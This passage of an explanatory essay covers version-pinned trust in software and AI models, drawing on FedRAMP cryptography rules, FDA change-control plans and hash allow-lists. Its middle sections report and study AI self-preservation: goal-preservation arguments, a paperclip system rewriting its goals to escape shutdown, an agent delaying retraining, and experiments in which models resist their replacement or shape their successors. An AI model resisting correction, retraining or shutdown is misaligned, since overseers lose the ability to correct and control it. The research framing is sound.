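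Cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that encrypts and signs data, are closer to the lenient case. US federal agencies must use modules that NIST has validated, and the validation covers a particular version. A cloud company can keep its government customers by running that version while NIST examines a new one. But if the old version has a known flaw, the company must choose between a validated module that attackers can exploit and a repaired one without validation.

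FedRAMP, the program that reviews cloud services for federal agencies, acknowledges in *Strengthening the Use of Cryptography to Secure Federal Cloud Systems* (2024) that providers may have to patch flaws faster than anyone can test and revalidate the software. It also quotes figures from the US cybersecurity agency showing that, of the flaws attackers are known to have used, they were exploiting 42 percent on the day of disclosure and 75 percent within 28 days. The figures leave out flaws that nobody exploited, but they suggest that a four-month review would come too late for most of the dangerous ones.

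In the policy that followed, FedRAMP (2025) generally prefers patched software without validation to validated software with known flaws. A provider may follow a module's "update stream", the latest patches whether or not NIST has validated them, but must keep evidence that updated major versions went to NIST's validation program within six months of release. FedRAMP also warns against creating pressure to rely on software with known flaws. This is good official evidence that the pressure exists, though FedRAMP doesn't count the patches that providers delayed.

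FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) allows even services in the most demanding class to use update streams of validated modules. An encryption algorithm added in an update doesn't qualify, because NIST has never validated it in that module.

### Customers who stay with an old version

Customers can hold back a change that the model's developer wants. Suppose a new version is worth 1 more a month to a customer, who would have to spend 6 on testing it. Switching gains the customer 6 if they will use the model for another 12 months, but loses them 1 if they will use it for only 5. In the second case, the customer keeps the old hash on the allow-list and ignores the new one. Software developers who pin a model version make a similar calculation when a newer one appears.

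The problem is worse when all parties must accept the same file. An improved file does worse than the old one until enough others use it, as with rival versions of CliqueBot, so nobody gains by switching to it first.

### Two reasons for a model to resist change

A model could have its own reasons to resist an update if it has goals and can affect its training. In a talk on "basic AI drives", the computer scientist Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that nearly all sufficiently powerful AI systems would try to preserve their goals. The argument goes as follows:

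1. The system chooses actions by how well they serve its present goal.
2. Changing the goal is one of the actions it can consider.
3. A future version with a different goal would probably do less for the present one.
4. The system therefore rates the change as bad and tries to prevent it.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates this with a system that makes paperclips and could switch its goal to making thumbtacks. The system compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and the old goal would usually lead to more.

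Omohundro's argument is about systems protecting their goals, not their weights. He expected the same systems to welcome changes that made them faster or better at learning. He also listed three cases in which a system might change its goal: the goal refers to its own stored form, it takes up so much memory that deleting part of it helps, or other agents can see it. In the third case, a system might add a desire for revenge, because seeing that desire may deter an opponent from attacking.

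Miller and colleagues develop the third exception, in which an agent with visible goals can gain trust by changing them. In their story, programmers are considering switching off the paperclip maker. It could promise to look after them, but they would have no reason to believe it. It therefore rewrites its goals to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and expects to make more paperclips as a result.

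Trust tied to exact weights gives an agent a reason to stay unchanged, because any change loses that trust, even one that makes the agent more trustworthy. Suppose an agent has a week to complete a purchase, and the seller accepts only its current hash. Even if the agent doesn't care which goals it has next month, it has a reason to put off retraining until the purchase is complete, because the seller would reject the retrained version. This reason depends on the agent wanting something that the seller's trust provides.

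The two reasons apply to different changes:

| Proposed change | Does preserving goals count against it? | Does trust tied to weights count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same goals, faster model, new hash not yet approved | No | Yes |
| New goals, new hash approved in advance | Yes | No |
| New goals, new hash not yet approved | Yes | Yes |
| Same goals, faster model, new hash approved in advance | No | No |

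The second reason disappears if an approved copy can finish the purchase while the developer retrains another, provided the agent doesn't care which copy makes it. This reason is also probably easier to remove than the first, because counterparties can change their approval rules without knowing what the agent wants.

### Experiments on resistance to modification

Recent experiments show that some language models argue against their own replacement. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) had 23 models judge 1,000 software upgrades twice with the same performance figures, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. Thirteen models each favored whichever system they were assigned to be in more than 40 percent of cases, keeping the old system when they were in use and choosing the new one when they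 were the replacement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 3.5 percent.

Models often cited switching costs or proven reliability in the first role, then dismissed the same concerns in the second. The scenarios contained no information about either, though both sound like concerns about trust. Migliarini and colleagues also mention a 2025 report of AI agents resisting shutdown, but critics attributed the resistance to conflicting instructions.

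In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the weights, the running process or the goal. The training text expressed no preferences. Models trained to identify with their weights were 45 percentage points more likely than the original models to reject a proposal to replace and delete them. Yet they approved their own shutdown 74 percent of the time if an identical copy would take over, compared with 18 percent if an unrelated model would. The existence of a copy mattered here too, although the models were answering hypothetical questions and had no income to lose.

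A third experiment comes closer to the trust reason. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained models to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. It lists the losses they were meant to cite when facing shutdown, including working relationships and their adjustment to particular users. Because the training taught this argument, the result can't show whether models would arrive at it themselves.

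None of these three experiments made a counterparty's acceptance depend on exact weights. Hao and Ho deliberately ruled out differences in performance, reliability and cost. A direct test could offer models the four changes in the table above and compare how often they object to each.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

A regulator can shorten the wait by approving future changes along with the original product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical software through predetermined change control plans. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts:

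- a list of the planned changes
- the methods and pass marks for testing them
- an assessment of their risks and benefits

Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make a listed change without a new application if the change passes the agreed tests. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application. A manufacturer that departs from the plan risks legal action, including seizure of the product. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan does not give unlimited permission for a model to keep learning on its own or for a manufacturer to replace it.

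The wait without a plan can be long. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined all 168 machine learning-enabled devices that the FDA authorized in 2024. The median review took 162 days overall, 151 days for devices that the FDA compared with one already on the market, and 372 days for new kinds of device. Many of the applications were for new products, so these times don't measure how long patches are delayed. But Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, confirm that manufacturers must submit repeated requests as they update their software.

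Only 28 of the 168 devices (16.7 percent) had a change plan. Almarie and colleagues suggest that manufacturers are unsure how to use one, and the FDA didn't publish its final guidance until December of that year.

One company, IMVARIA, has published an update made under such a plan. Its program Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from chest scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the authorized version with its successor on the same 300 patients. The plan required evidence that the new version was at most 10 percentage points worse.

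| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Patients without the disease whom it cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% |

The new version passed, although the study was too small to show that it was better. The new version also uses a patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When these are missing, as lung capacity was for 29 of the patients, the original version is used instead. This resembles the lenient case in the model, because the original version keeps working alongside the new one.

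A 10-point margin would be risky if developers compared each version only with the previous one. In large enough studies, five updates that each lost 5 points could all pass, for a total loss of 25 points. The Fibresolve plan guards against this by also requiring the new version to meet the original product's minimum scores.

### Succession and trust in the developer

A developer could also transfer trust to new weights by signing a statement that their hash replaces the old one. A customer who trusts the signing key would check the signature, add the new hash to the allow-list and remove the old one. The system in the opening example would then face no wait and no refusals. It would earn 12 × (10 + x), so any improvement would raise its earnings from the first month.

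Removing the old hash matters because an attacker could otherwise reinstall an old version with a known flaw. Korthaus, Sadeghi and colleagues call this the version rollback problem in *A practical property-based bootstrap architecture* (2009) and propose a defense that works even if the machine's owner is dishonest. But a customer who removes the old hash at once has no trusted version to return to if the new one fails. For updates that don't fix security flaws, accepting both hashes for a short, fixed period would be a reasonable compromise.

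A signature doesn't guarantee good behavior, so it matters who holds the key. If the old model had to approve its successor, a model with goals could refuse a correction or shape its replacement. Hao and Ho gave their models a hypothetical choice of this kind. Models trained to identify with their goal made the successor a continuation of themselves, instead of having it follow the operator, 44 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the original models.

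If the developer holds the key, accepting a successor means trusting the developer. FedRAMP's 2025 policy partly takes this approach, suggesting that a software provider's record of getting modules validated be considered when judging an unvalidated update. Such trust lets fixes through quickly, but anyone who steals the key can pass off any file as an update. Relying on a record also favors established companies, because newcomers have none.

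Sealed data raises the same question of whom to trust. Bechtold's *Property-based Sealing* describes a proposal to seal data to security properties instead of exact hashes. Someone would then have to run an "Update Certification Authority" to decide which updates have those properties, except where a proof could show this.

### What testers gain from a frozen model

A frozen model is one that testers have already examined, so a review period has benefits as well as costs. Suppose an update would save customers 2 a month but has a 5 percent chance of introducing a hidden fault that costs them 50 a month. Releasing it at once changes their position over 12 months by

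12 × (2 − 0.05 × 50) = −6.

Now suppose four months of testing would catch four out of five such faults, and the developer would cancel the update if testers found one. The developer then releases the update 96 percent of the time, and a hidden fault remains with a probability of only 1 percent. Over the last 8 months, customers gain on average

8 × (0.96 × 2 − 0.01 × 50) = 11.4.

They do best to keep the old version until the tests are complete.

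For an urgent repair, however, immediate release is better than testing first. If the update saves 10 a month, releasing it at once gains 90, while testing first gains about 73. A single waiting period for every change will therefore be too short for some updates or too long for others. FedRAMP's policy reflects this by putting security patches ahead of validation, but it lets a provider keep a flawed module if other defenses already block the attack.
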